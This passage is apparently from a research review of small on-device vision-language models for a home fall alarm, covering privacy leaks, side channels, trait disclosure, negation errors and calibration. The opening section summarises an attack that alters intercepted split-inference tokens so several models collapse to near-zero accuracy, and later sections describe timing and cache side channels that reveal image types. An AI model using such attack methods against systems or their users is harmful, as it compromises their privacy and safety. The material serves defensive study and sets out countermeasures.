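|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.54 → 0.00 | 78.90 → 30.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.87 → 0.00 | 83.70 → 15.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.39 → 0.08 | 84.00 → 2.00 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.03 → 25.00 | 81.30 → 15.70 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.20 → 80.01 | 82.70 → 65.50 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.99 → 86.22 | 86.60 → 81.20 |

The largest drop is 88.31 percentage points, but two of the InternVL models barely changed on MMBench. Size alone does not protect a model, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed as completely as the 3-billion-parameter one. Choosing the tokens took about 36 milliseconds, while sending them over a 5G connection took more than 1.7 seconds, so the added delay would be unlikely to reveal the attacker.

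The Qwen models scored zero on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing and suggests that they stopped giving usable answers. The attack didn't aim for any particular answer, but it could still keep the fall alarm from sounding if the program counts an unreadable reply as "no".

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and rewrite the traffic. PerceptionGuard prevents this with the kind of encryption that protects websites, which lets the server detect any change. The result therefore matters mainly for unprotected links and hacked relays. Li and colleagues tested delivery between glasses and phone using a CRC, a checksum that catches accidental errors but not changes by an attacker who recomputes it. SAGE's main reader is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model that fell to zero under Zhang and colleagues' attack, though nobody has tried the attack on SAGE's compressed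 packets. Encryption does not prevent inversion by the server itself, so inversion is the more serious objection to split inference.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

Deferral keeps the small model but limits which cases it decides alone. The device computes a confidence p in its answer, acts on that answer if p is at least some threshold τ, and otherwise passes the case to a larger model or a person.

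The threshold should depend on what a mistake costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs L, passing a case on costs c, and the reviewer is always right. If the model acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)L, so it should act only when this is no more than c. That gives

τ = 1 − c/L.

If a mistake is 100 times as harmful as sending a case to a reviewer, the small model should act alone only when it is at least 99 percent confident. This assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong in a fraction e of cases, the threshold falls to 1 − e − c/L, where c is the harm from a review and L is the harm from a mistake. Missing a fall usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a program that checks whether someone has fallen should require more confidence for "no" than for "yes".

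This assumes that p, the model's confidence, is close to its real chance of being right, which is doubtful for small models. Deferral also doesn't catch confident mistakes. If the model is 99.5 percent sure that the floor is empty, nobody reviews the frame, even if it shows a hand behind the sofa.

Muthineni tested a simple version in which the phone answered if its confidence passed a tuned threshold and otherwise sent the full picture to GPT-4o. Accuracy on VizWiz rose from 62 to 81 percent of the cloud level, and the DocVQA score from 58 to 84 percent. The cloud bill was 43 percent of the cost of sending everything, so if each question costs about the same, roughly 43 percent of the pictures left the phone. Sending 43 percent of them at random would have brought VizWiz to about 78 percent (62 + 0.43 × 38). On that rough estimate, the confidence score was only slightly better than chance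 at picking the VizWiz questions that needed help, though it did noticeably better on documents.

The delay in that test ranged from 210 to 680 milliseconds, depending on whether the phone or the server answered. This hardly matters for a fall alarm, but a robot moving at one metre per second would travel up to 68 centimetres before the answer arrived. A person takes far longer to reply and may be asleep.

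The pictures that the small model passes on are likely to be especially private. A fall-detection model is likely to have low confidence when someone is low down, partly covered or in an odd position, such as when dressing or lying in bed. If the living-room camera passed on 5 percent of its frames, 72 pictures a day would leave the house. Sending a scene graph instead would expose less, but the small model would have to generate it from the same pictures that gave it low confidence.

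If those 72 pictures went to the daughter instead, she would soon stop looking at them. A night nurse responsible for sixty such rooms would receive a picture every 20 seconds. Raising the threshold to catch more mistakes sends reviewers even more pictures, and their error rate e rises as they tire.

Some kinds of deferral keep the picture inside the house. A larger model on another computer in the house could review doubtful frames, if the owner is willing to pay for the machine. The system can also play the question "Are you okay?" through a loudspeaker, as Junca and Junca's does, and phone the woman's daughter only if the woman asks for help or doesn't answer. This takes a few seconds and exposes no picture, but 72 questions a day would be a nuisance, and she may not hear them if she has taken out her hearing aids for the night.

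## Does local processing keep the image private?

Local processing can still leak private information about a picture, even if the device sends no picture, embedding or token to a server. Another program on the same device may be able to measure how long the model takes to process the picture, and the model's text output may describe the people in it.

### What running time reveals

A side channel is information that leaks through running time, memory use or other traces of a computation, not through its output. Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, demonstrated one in VLMs that use dynamic tiling, where the number of tiles depends on an image's shape. The number of views that such a model has to process is

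N = (m × n) + 1,

where m × n is the grid of tiles and the 1 is the shrunken view of the whole image. In LLaVA-NeXT, the main model they tested, a portrait photograph gets a 1 × 2 grid and needs three views. A square picture gets a 2 × 2 grid and needs five. More views keep the processor busy for longer, and another program can notice this without access to the picture.

Hadad and Guri ran the model on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-13700 processor, using 250 synthetic images per category. Square images took about 110 seconds on average, and portrait and landscape images took about 48. The running times of the two groups did not overlap, so running time alone was enough to classify every image correctly as square or non-square. It was not enough to tell portrait from landscape, because both need three views.

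The leak comes from the tiling and is not specific to one model or chip. The older LLaVA-1.5, which shrinks every picture to the same fixed square, took nearly the same time for every shape. Qwen2-VL, from a different developer, took about 60 percent longer for square images. On a second desktop with an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X processor, the times were 18 and 29 seconds. Their ratio, 1.61, is close to the 5/3 expected if time is proportional to the number of views.

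An image's shape reveals little by itself, since a square picture could show almost anything, but it reveals more to someone who knows the owner's habits. If an engineering firm photographs its contracts as portrait pages and its drawings as squares, someone who knows this could tell from the running times when an employee is working on drawings.

### What the cache adds

The processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that running programs share. When the model needs data that isn't there, the processor fetches it from main memory and counts a "miss". Some systems let ordinary programs read this count, because developers use it to find slow code.

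Hadad and Guri tested whether the number of misses depends on what a picture shows by giving the model images that were all 672 by 672 pixels. The running times differed by less than 3 percent. The average number of misses was 16.9 billion for random noise, 17.6 billion for text documents, 17.8 billion for imitation landscapes and 17.9 billion for imitation X-rays. They argue that the number differs because dense pictures make the vision encoder use more data.

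That explanation may be wrong, because a standard vision encoder performs the same operations on any two images of the same size. The model may instead have written longer replies about busier pictures. Writing the reply took up to 5 percent of the running time, and the counts for documents and X-rays differ by less than 2 percent, so reply length could account for the difference. If so, the count would still leak information, but a defence aimed at the encoder would not address the source of the leak.

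Hadad and Guri then used time and misses together to sort images into four kinds, each with a fixed shape. They trained a simple classifier on 70 percent of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Imitation image | Shape | Share of these images found | Share of these guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical report | Portrait | 73% | 92% |
| Chest X-ray | Portrait | 93% | 78% |
| Encrypted data | Square | 100% | 79% |
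| Technical drawing | Square | 67% | 100% |

Overall accuracy was 84 percent. Running time alone would have given about 50 percent, because it always identified the right shape but left the two kinds of that shape to guesswork. The cache added the other 34 points, approximately.

The attack would be less reliable where X-rays are rare. If 5 of every 100 portrait images in a clinic were X-rays and the rest were reports, the classifier would label about 30 as X-rays at the rates in the table, but only about 5 of those labels would be correct. Even a correct guess gives the attacker only the kind of image, not the picture, the patient's name or the diagnosis.

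### From a desktop to a phone or a home camera

Software generated all the test images. A real X-ray has large dark areas, and a real medical report may contain a logo, a table or a stamp, so the gap between the two could be smaller or larger than in the test. Hadad and Guri also chose to make their X-rays portrait, but they describe real ones as square or landscape when they discuss clinics.

The attacker needs a program already running on the machine. Hadad and Guri assume that it runs under the victim's user account but can't open the picture or capture the screen. On many desktop computers, a program running under the user's account could read the user's files directly. The side channel matters more on phones, which separate apps more strictly, but recent versions of Android also block ordinary apps from reading the processor statistics used in the test. An app could instead time a small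 calculation, which would slow down while the model was busy, but nobody has shown that this works against a VLM on a phone.

The cache attack also needs a system setting that lets ordinary programs read the miss counts. Hadad and Guri call this setting a common default in one passage and something developers often switch on in another. The signal survived when they kept two more processor cores busy, but it disappeared on the AMD machine, where noise and X-rays both produced 4.6 billion misses. They attribute the loss to the AMD machine's larger cache, which is 64 MB against 30 MB on the Intel machine. They expect small devices to leak more because their caches are smaller, which is plausible but untested. Many small devices also run the model on a graphics or neural chip rather than the main processor.

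The timing leak is more likely to carry over to small models. On a Pixel 9, Hashmi and colleagues found that the base model took about twice as long to process the small square image as the larger oblong one, while Flash took nearly seven times as long to process the oblong image as the square one. An observer who could measure how long processing took could easily tell the two images apart.

The living-room camera is much less exposed than a document app, because all its frames have the same size and need the same number of views. But if a gate ran the model only after sudden sound or movement, another program could tell from how busy the processor is when the woman gets up at night.

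### Making every picture take the same work

A developer can close the timing leak by making the model process five views for every picture, adding padding when the picture needs fewer. On the Intel machine, this would increase the processing time for a portrait image from 49 to 111 seconds. Delaying the answer instead would not help, because the attacker can observe when the processor goes idle.

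Hadad and Guri also suggest a privacy mode that turns tiling off and shrinks every picture to one fixed size. For a small model on a phone, this could be faster as well as safer. If an app shrank every picture to 512 by 512 pixels and ran Flash, each would take about six seconds on a Pixel 9. Shrinking a picture loses detail, so a fall alarm might still work well enough, but an app that reads the small print on a prescription would not.

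The operating system has to handle the cache leak. It can block ordinary programs from reading the cache-miss counts, which has no downside for most owners. It could also add random memory activity while the model runs, but this would reduce speed and battery life.

### What the text gives away

A camera must send some information off the device to raise an alarm. In the living-room design, it sends a yes or a no once a minute. Nearly every answer is no, which tells an outsider very little, but a single yes reveals something about the woman's health. A camera that writes descriptions, as Apple's rumoured one would, reveals far more.

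Models often mention traits that nobody asked about. Kim, Swetha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-LLaVA*, built a benchmark called PRISM that covers age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight. Its smaller set has 248 pictures from the web, chosen to show these traits clearly. The larger has 2,000 pictures, drawn mostly from existing benchmarks. Some questions ask for a trait directly, and some of those add an order not to refuse. Others only ask the model to describe the picture or the people in it. For these open requests, the protection score for trait j is

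L_j = 1 − (1/N) × (B_1 + B_2 + … + B_N),

where B_n is 1 if reply n mentions the trait and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the replies separately.

LLaVA-OneVision, a small model with half a billion parameters, averaged 52.0 percent on the 248 pictures by GPT-4's count, while seven models with 4 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 35.3 and 54.8 percent. Size made little difference to how much the models revealed without being asked directly. When asked directly, the small model never refused a question about age, gender or race, and it refused fewer than one in ten questions about eye colour or weight.

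Averaging over traits makes the leak look smaller than it is. Kim and colleagues trained their own copy of the small model on the usual data and tested it on the 2,000 pictures. By GPT-4's count, its replies avoided each trait 74.7 percent of the time on average, but only 3.0 percent of them avoided all five (19.4 percent by Gemini's count). Gender was the trait they revealed most often. The daughter learns nothing from the word "woman", but an advertiser could use it to work out who lives in the house.

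### Training the model to leave traits out

The habit comes at least partly from training data. Kim and colleagues found more than 400,000 references to gender and about 54,000 to age in the data used to train LLaVA, a widely used family of open models. They had GPT-4o rewrite the data. If a question asked for one of the five traits, GPT-4o changed the answer to a refusal. If an answer mentioned a trait unprompted, GPT-4o substituted neutral words, so "a young Asian man is reading a book" became "a person is reading a book". It left the rest of the data unchanged.

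A half-billion-parameter model trained on the rewritten data averaged 97.1 percent on open requests over the 248 pictures, compared with 51.1 percent for a copy trained on the original data. When Gemini was used for scoring, the average rose from 53.6 to 90.7 percent. The model trained on the rewritten data also refused every direct question about age, gender, race and weight. It did better on open requests than a 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way, apparently because the larger model writes longer descriptions, with more chances for a mistake.

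Eye colour was the exception, with the small model refusing only 38 percent of direct questions about it, or 30 percent when the question included the order not to refuse. By Gemini's count, the copy trained on the original data had refused 48 percent of the questions without that order, so the new data may not have helped. On the larger set, however, the model refused almost every question about eye colour. The smaller set includes close-ups of eyes, which may explain the difference.

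Telling a small model not to reveal private biometric information doesn't work. A supplement to a later version of *Safe-LLaVA* describes a test in which the prompt included this instruction. The half-billion-parameter model without the special training still didn't refuse any requests. GPT-4o refused every direct question even without such a prompt, but only 36.2 percent of its open descriptions avoided all five traits. Refusing direct questions is therefore a poor guide to what a model reveals in open descriptions.

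The retrained 7-billion-parameter model kept roughly the same scores on general tests, but that doesn't show how much a model with half a billion parameters would lose. Some applications also need the traits that the retrained model withholds. A pool alarm has to distinguish a toddler from an adult, and a blind person may reasonably want to know who is in a photograph. For a fall alarm, a simpler remedy is for the surrounding program to forward only "fall" or "no fall" and discard the rest of the reply.

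*PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) changes the picture instead of the model. It alters the pixels faintly so that a VLM tends to leave these traits out of its descriptions and refuse direct questions about them. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method cut mentions of the traits in descriptions by 59.8 to 85.9 percent. Where the cut was largest, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 60.6 to 45.5 percent. The method could help someone who posts a photograph that strangers may later feed to a model. It does little for the cleaner in the living room, who can't alter the frames before the camera's model processes them.

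### Joining harmless descriptions into a profile

A description that doesn't mention name, age or race can still help identify someone when combined with other descriptions. Liu, Le and Carlsson (2025), in *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, tested this on about 11,000 pictures of celebrities, 1,500 of cars and 1,451 of tattoos. They asked six open VLMs ten questions about each picture and stored the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted language model, then combined the answers about the same person, car or tattoo into a story. One story placed a silver Bentley with a European-looking number plate on grass near people under an umbrella and also beside the ocean.

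PaliGemma, one of the six models, is small, with 3 billion parameters. When asked only to describe the picture, it correctly named the celebrity in 13.0 percent of its answers. When asked to identify the person and describe the surroundings, it gave the correct name in 32.4 percent. The corresponding rates for LLaVA-1.6, which has 7 billion parameters, were 2.2 and 13.1 percent. The smaller model leaked more names, but the two also differ in design and training, so these results don't show that size caused the gap.

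Liu and colleagues counted any number written after a word like "plate" as a leak, even if the number was wrong. Across the six models, only 1.37 percent of the flagged answers contained the full correct plate. Another VLM, MiniCPM-V, then read 87.1 percent of the plates in the flagged pictures. An attacker with the pictures could therefore use a weak model to find the useful ones and a better model to read them. Discarding the frame helps because an attacker with only the text can't take the second step.

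These are public pictures of famous people, whose names probably appear in the training data. A VLM is unlikely to be able to name the woman in the living room, but someone who obtains her camera's log doesn't need it to, because every entry comes from her home. Liu and colleagues also measured leaks in separate answers and showed the profiles combined from them only as examples, so there is no error rate for the profiles.

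Descriptions from a home camera would be easy to combine. One description a minute makes 43,200 in a 30-day month, and at 100 characters each they would fill about 4 MB, small enough to attach to an email. A single entry such as "A person is in the kitchen at 3:10 a.m." reveals little, but thirty like it suggest that the person sleeps badly. Entries about a pill box and a weekly visitor with a medical bag suggest that the person is ill, and a gap every Thursday afternoon would show a burglar when the home is likely to be empty.

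Withholding the five traits in PRISM would not prevent this, since none of those entries mentions any of them. Liu and colleagues' own defence, ChainShield, alters a picture so that a VLM describes something harmless, such as sheep in a field, but a fall alarm that relied on that description would not work. It is more practical to keep no log, or to delete each description as soon as the program has decided whether to raise an alarm.

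### Google's on-device AI seal

Deleting the log doesn't help if an attacker controls the operating system and can read each frame while the model processes it. Google is building a defence against such an attacker. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) described it in May as part of Android 17, and *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) set out the design on 7 October.

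The on-device AI seal puts private data in a protected virtual machine, which works like a separate computer inside the phone with its own memory. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, stops the rest of the phone from reading that memory. Google's *Android Security* reports that the hypervisor, pKVM, has passed the SESIP Level 5 security evaluation. A database, a model and an assistant can share the protected space, and the design lets only the finished answer leave. If a fall alarm ran there and the seal worked as intended, even an attacker in full control of Android could not read the image from the model's memory.

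For now, the seal mainly protects stored data. Ang and Jiang describe running models inside it as a future integration. According to *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك* (2026), an article on the Arabic-language news site elbalad.news, Google has begun rolling out the protected storage but has not named the phones that have it or given a date for the rest. The same article warns that a phone with a compatible chip may still run its assistant outside the protected space. Help Net Security reports that the seal works alongside Private AI Compute, a cloud service, so a phone with the seal may still process some data in the cloud.

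Ang and Jiang's examples are emails, messages and calendar events. A camera frame is harder to protect because it first has to get from the camera into the protected space. If it passes through the main operating system on the way, an attacker who controls that system could copy it.

Isolating the model's memory wouldn't necessarily hide its running time. The model would still occupy the phone's processor for longer on a square image than on a portrait one, unless its developer made both take the same amount of work. Isolation also can't protect an answer after it leaves that memory. Once the message "Your mother has fallen" appears on the daughter's phone, any app she has allowed to read her notifications can read it.

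## Do small models fail differently or only more often?

Keeping pictures on the device doesn't prevent a model from misreading them. If small VLMs make the same mistakes as large ones, only more often, a designer can measure the error rate and decide whether it is low enough. If they also make different mistakes, a safeguard designed around a large model's errors may not catch those.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) sorts errors into three main kinds. In object blindness, the model misses something prominent, such as a person on the floor. In semantic drift, it finds the right object but gets something about it wrong, for example by reporting that the person is sitting. In prior bias, it guesses the answer that is usually true of such scenes. Because a stove is off for most of the day, a model that always answers "off" will nearly always be right, but it will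 miss every case in which the stove is on.

These errors need different safeguards. A second sensor, such as a thermal camera, could catch a person the model missed. It would help less when the model misidentifies a person's posture, where a network trained only on posture would be more useful. To catch an answer based on what is usually true instead of on the image, a tester has to turn the stove on and see whether the answer changes.

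### Two models on 4,000 samples

Erol compared SmolVLM2-500M, which has half a billion parameters stored at 16 bits, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about 7.6 billion stored at 4 bits. Each model answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a collection of everyday questions about photographs, and wrote captions for 2,000 photographs from COCO. The small model got 47.8 percent of the VQAv2 questions right, and the larger one got 55.6 percent. On COCO, the small model scored slightly higher, at 92.2 percent compared with 91.0 percent.

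The caption scores are a weak measure of quality. Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared one content word with the reference caption, so a caption that mentions a bench can pass even if the rest is wrong. For this reason, he warns against treating the two models as equally good at captions. His example of a failed caption shares the word "bench" with its reference, so he may not have applied the rule consistently.

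The models differ in size, precision and design, so the comparison can't show which of these caused a difference. Erol also ran both on a desktop graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 5090, so his results describe the models' answers but not how they would run on a phone, where the software and number format may differ.

To find out what kinds of errors the models made, Erol had GPT-4o classify 100 failures per model on each dataset. He reports the three main kinds as percentages and the rest as counts. Converted to counts, they are:

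| Kind of error, per 100 failures | VQAv2, small | VQAv2, larger | COCO, small | COCO, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Wrong attribute | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
| Guess from habit | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong position or count | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

The small model's failed captions missed objects far more often, which is the more worrying error for a fall alarm. On VQAv2, the larger model more often guessed from learned patterns, the opposite of what Erol expected from earlier work on small models. A larger language model has probably learned more about what scenes usually contain, which could strengthen this tendency. But the counts, 3 and 11, are small, and the gap could be narrower in another sample of failures.

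The classification is also uncertain because GPT-4o received only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, not the pictures. If the reference answer is "dog" and the model's answer is "cat", the text isn't enough to determine whether the model overlooked the dog or mistook it for a cat.

### Asking whether something is not there

The two models differed most clearly on questions containing the word "not". Erol took 100 samples per dataset, all of which both models had answered correctly, and gave each model four more prompts about every picture. The table shows how many of the 100 replies he counted as successes.

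| Prompt | Reply counted as a success | VQAv2, small | VQAv2, larger | COCO, small | COCO, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is not depicted here? | Leaves out the earlier answer | 94 | 47 | 100 | 97 |
| Name something absent | Leaves out the earlier answer | 99 | 56 | 100 | 99 |
| Is it true that [earlier answer] is NOT shown? | "No" | 2 | 49 | 0 | 86 |
| The answer is NOT [earlier answer]. What is it? | Gives a different word | 39 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

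When Erol asked whether something visible in a COCO image was NOT shown, the small model wrongly answered yes in all 100 trials, and the larger model in 14. If the living-room program asked "Is it true that nobody is on the floor?" while the woman lay there, a model with this fault would answer yes, so no alarm would sound.

Erol suggests that the small model processed the question as if the word "not" were absent. It may instead tend to say yes to any yes/no question. *VaPR* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL all lean towards "Yes", even where "No" is correct. Erol's four prompts can't separate the two explanations because they don't include the plain question "Is it true that this is shown?" A model that ignores "not" could still correctly answer the alarm's question, "Is a person lying on the floor?", but one that always says yes would make the alarm phone the daughter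 every minute.

The wording may also have confused the small model. For COCO, the question quoted a whole sentence, the model's own earlier caption, rather than asking about a single object. Erol acknowledges that the larger model may simply be better at following a complicated prompt. But even large models have trouble with this kind of question. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that VLMs struggled most when they had to reject a false premise or decline to answer.

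The small model did better on the first two prompts on VQAv2, which is evidence against concluding that it simply can't handle negation. But those prompts are easy to pass, because a reply counts as a success if it leaves out the earlier answer, even if it names something else that is plainly visible. The fourth prompt is worse because it says the model's correct answer is wrong and rewards the model for changing it. VQAv2 answers can also be "yes" or a number, and asking whether "yes" is NOT shown in a picture makes little sense.

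These flaws make the combined scores, 66.8 percent for the small model and 79.2 for the larger, hard to interpret. Nearly all of the gap comes from COCO. On VQAv2 the gap is 4.5 points, which could easily be chance. The 100 wrong answers out of 100 are more convincing, because flawed scoring would not turn a correct "no" into a "yes".

### The parts inside the small model

Erol proposes that the small model failed because its language part, the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, overrode what the picture showed. He gives the size of its vision encoder as about 400 million parameters.

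This list appears to be wrong. Marafioti and colleagues describe the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM as a 93-million-parameter encoder joined to the 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2. Hugging Face's *SmolVLM2-500M-Video*, the developer's documentation for the newer model that Erol tested, names the base-size encoder from the same family and the same language model. The components in the list and those described by the developers both add up to roughly half a billion parameters, which may be why the error went unnoticed.

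The language part is therefore about 2.7 times as large as Erol thought. It is still about a twentieth of the size of the larger model's, so a weak language part remains a possible cause. But the model doesn't pair a large encoder with a tiny language model, a design Marafioti and colleagues tested and rejected as inefficient.

In the same documentation, Hugging Face says SmolVLM is "not intended for high-stakes scenarios" or for critical decisions that affect someone's well-being. A fall alarm probably fits that description.

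### Negation in larger models

Tests of negation on more models only partly support Erol's finding. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from seven families on 7,379 two-choice questions and on versions negated by GPT-4o, such as "Who did not write this book?" People got 89 percent of a sample of the negated questions right.

A rough calculation can estimate how often a model takes the word "not" into account. Suppose a model answers a share a of plain questions correctly and takes "not" into account in a share k of negated ones. When it ignores "not", it picks the right answer only if it would have got the plain question wrong. Its accuracy on negated questions is then

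n = ka + (1 − k)(1 − a).

Solving for k gives the last column of the table. The other figures are from *NegVQA*.

| Model | Plain questions, % right | Negated questions, % right | Estimated share where "not" counted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, 1 billion | 80.7 | 32.2 | 21 |
| Molmo, 72 billion | 87.5 | 74.5 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-VL, 1.3 billion | 75.0 | 37.2 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-VL, 7 billion | 79.8 | 41.9 | 36 |
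| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 85.4 | 53.4 | 55 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 88.8 | 57.2 | 59 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion | 92.2 | 72.7 | 77 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 73.3 | 47.9 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 74.3 | 40.3 | 30 |

The smallest Molmo and DeepSeek models scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The largest models clearly did better, but larger models within a family aren't always better. LLaVA-1.5 did worse at larger sizes, and the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

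The formula shows how a better model can score lower on negated questions. If k stays at 0.3 while accuracy on plain questions rises from 70 to 90 percent, accuracy on negated questions falls from 42 to 34 percent, because the model gets better at answering the question as if "not" were absent. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for a U-shaped pattern in some model families, where performance falls and then recovers as models grow. They also suggest that the training data is a cause, since only 1.1 percent of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not".

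A designer can avoid part of this problem by never using "not" in a question. The designer could also prompt the model with both "Is a person on the floor?" and "Is the floor empty?" for the same frame, and treat two yes answers as a failed reading. This would expose a model that always answers yes, but it would require running the model twice.

### Confidence and calibration

Deferring doubtful cases works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct.

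Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. Erol computed each answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. He then sorted the N answers into ten bins by confidence. If bin m holds n_m answers, with accuracy acc_m and average confidence conf_m, then

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|.

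A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. On VQAv2, all 2,000 of the larger model's answers landed in the top bin, with an average confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 0.556. Its error is therefore

ECE = (2,000 / 2,000) × |0.556 − 0.999| = 0.443.

If every answer has a confidence of 0.999, no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A threshold of 0.99 accepts all 2,000 answers, including the 888 wrong ones, and a threshold of 0.9995 sends all 2,000 for review.

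The small model was better calibrated on VQAv2, with an ECE of 0.228, but its confidence was not much more useful for identifying correct answers. Its accuracy stayed between 42 and 46 percent at confidences from 0.4 to 0.8, and rose clearly only above 0.9, to 72 percent. A threshold of 0.9 would keep 144 of the 2,000 answers, about 40 of them wrong, and send the other 1,856 for review.

On COCO, the larger model was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.087 against 0.431 for the small model. The small model's captions were nearly all correct by the one-word rule, but most had confidences between 0.4 and 0.6. A caption can be worded in many ways, which lowers the probability of each word even when the caption is right. A threshold suited to short answers would therefore reject nearly every caption.

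The larger model's constant confidence may also come from how the software recorded it. Erol suggests that short answers explain part of it, because the probability of a single word can easily approach 1. But the average token probability was 0.998 on captions too. At that rate, the model would produce the same 15-token caption about 97 percent of the time (0.998¹⁵ ≈ 0.97), which is hard to believe when so many other captions would fit the same image. A setting that sharpens the probabilities before the software records them would produce the same pattern. In that case, the original probabilities might still separate some right answers from wrong ones.

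### Stated confidence and token probability

A model can have a low ECE and still be useless for deferral. If it is right 90 percent of the time and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, its ECE is zero, but nobody can tell which answers to check. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, therefore prefers AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means a confidence threshold could perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

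Ferdous tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM-Instruct, two models of about 2 billion parameters, by having them choose among four answers for each of 100 food photographs. He repeated the test with blur, glare, heavy compression and other faults typical of phone photographs, for 3,800 answers in all. He compared the confidence written in each model's output with the average probability of its answer tokens.

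The models' stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2-VL-2B's average confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, and its AUROC was usually about 0.5. Even with the best prompt Ferdous tried, SmolVLM gave a readable number in only one of five attempts and otherwise just named the dish. Stated confidence isn't reliable in large models either. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most ordinary VLMs had an ECE above 0.25 in most tests of stated confidence, although OpenAI's o3 did consistently well.

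Token probability worked much better for Qwen2-VL-2B. Under severe glare, the model got 13 of 100 photographs wrong, and the AUROC was 0.91. The AUROC was 0.92 on clean photographs, but accuracy there was 99 percent, so that figure depends on how a single wrong answer ranked. SmolVLM's results were weaker, and several could be due to chance. Erol found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence stayed at 0.999, but this 2-billion-parameter one produced a useful signal, so constant confidence is not common to all Qwen models.

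Token confidence did not reliably signal errors on dark, noisy images. When Ferdous cut brightness to 15 percent and added noise, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent, slightly below guessing, and SmolVLM's fell from 97 to 42 percent. Qwen2-VL-2B's token confidence dropped by only about 0.06. The AUROC was 0.62 for Qwen2-VL-2B and 0.54 for SmolVLM, neither clearly better than chance.

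This is a serious problem for the living-room camera, because a woman who gets up at night may fall in the dark. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model processes the image. A few lines of code could measure the frame's brightness and switch on an infrared lamp, or report that the image is too dark. Adjusting the confidence scores afterwards doesn't solve the problem. A standard correction that Ferdous fitted on clean pictures improved the ECE in most conditions but worsened it in severe darkness, from 0.650 to 0.756.

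Neither Erol nor Ferdous compares the calibration of different-sized models from the same family, so their results don't show whether small models are worse calibrated because they are small.

### Blur and precision

Erol also blurred 100 pictures that both models had answered correctly, using a filter with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. Each model then got three wrong, on different pictures. With so few failures, the test could have missed a moderate difference between the models, but it gives no reason to think that blur causes more errors in the small one.

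He then ran two further models on the same pictures to separate the effects of precision and size:

| Model | Bits per weight | Right before blur | Right after blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 81 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 100 | 97 |

In the last two rows, the 4-bit and 16-bit versions both finished at 97 after blurring. The 4-bit version lost three points and the 16-bit version none because they started at different scores. Erol had selected pictures that the 4-bit version got right, so it could only get worse. The losses therefore don't support Erol's conclusion that 4-bit storage makes the model more sensitive to blur. The same selection affects the comparison of the two Qwen sizes, and a difference of four pictures is weak evidence that the larger one resists blur better.

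### Comparing sizes within one family

Comparisons within a model family remove some of the differences that make Erol's result hard to interpret. The most controlled one, in *Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025), gives the best evidence that small models fail differently. Endo and Yeung-Levy trained VLMs with the same vision encoder and data, changing only the size of the language model, from 8 billion parameters down to 0.6 billion.

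With the smaller language model, performance fell only modestly on most tasks, including tests of science knowledge, but it fell by 48 percent on locating objects and by 38 percent on judging which pictures look alike. The drop was generally larger on tasks that depended more on the picture. This is a concern for a fall alarm, which depends almost entirely on the picture.

Endo and Yeung-Levy then split the task between two models. The first wrote down the relevant visual details, and the second, a language model, answered the question from those notes. Shrinking the first model's language part from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 15 points on familiar kinds of task and 7 on a new benchmark. Shrinking the second model, which did the reasoning, had about as large an effect. This counts against Muthineni's view that small models perceive images well enough and fail mainly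 at reasoning, although his claim concerned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

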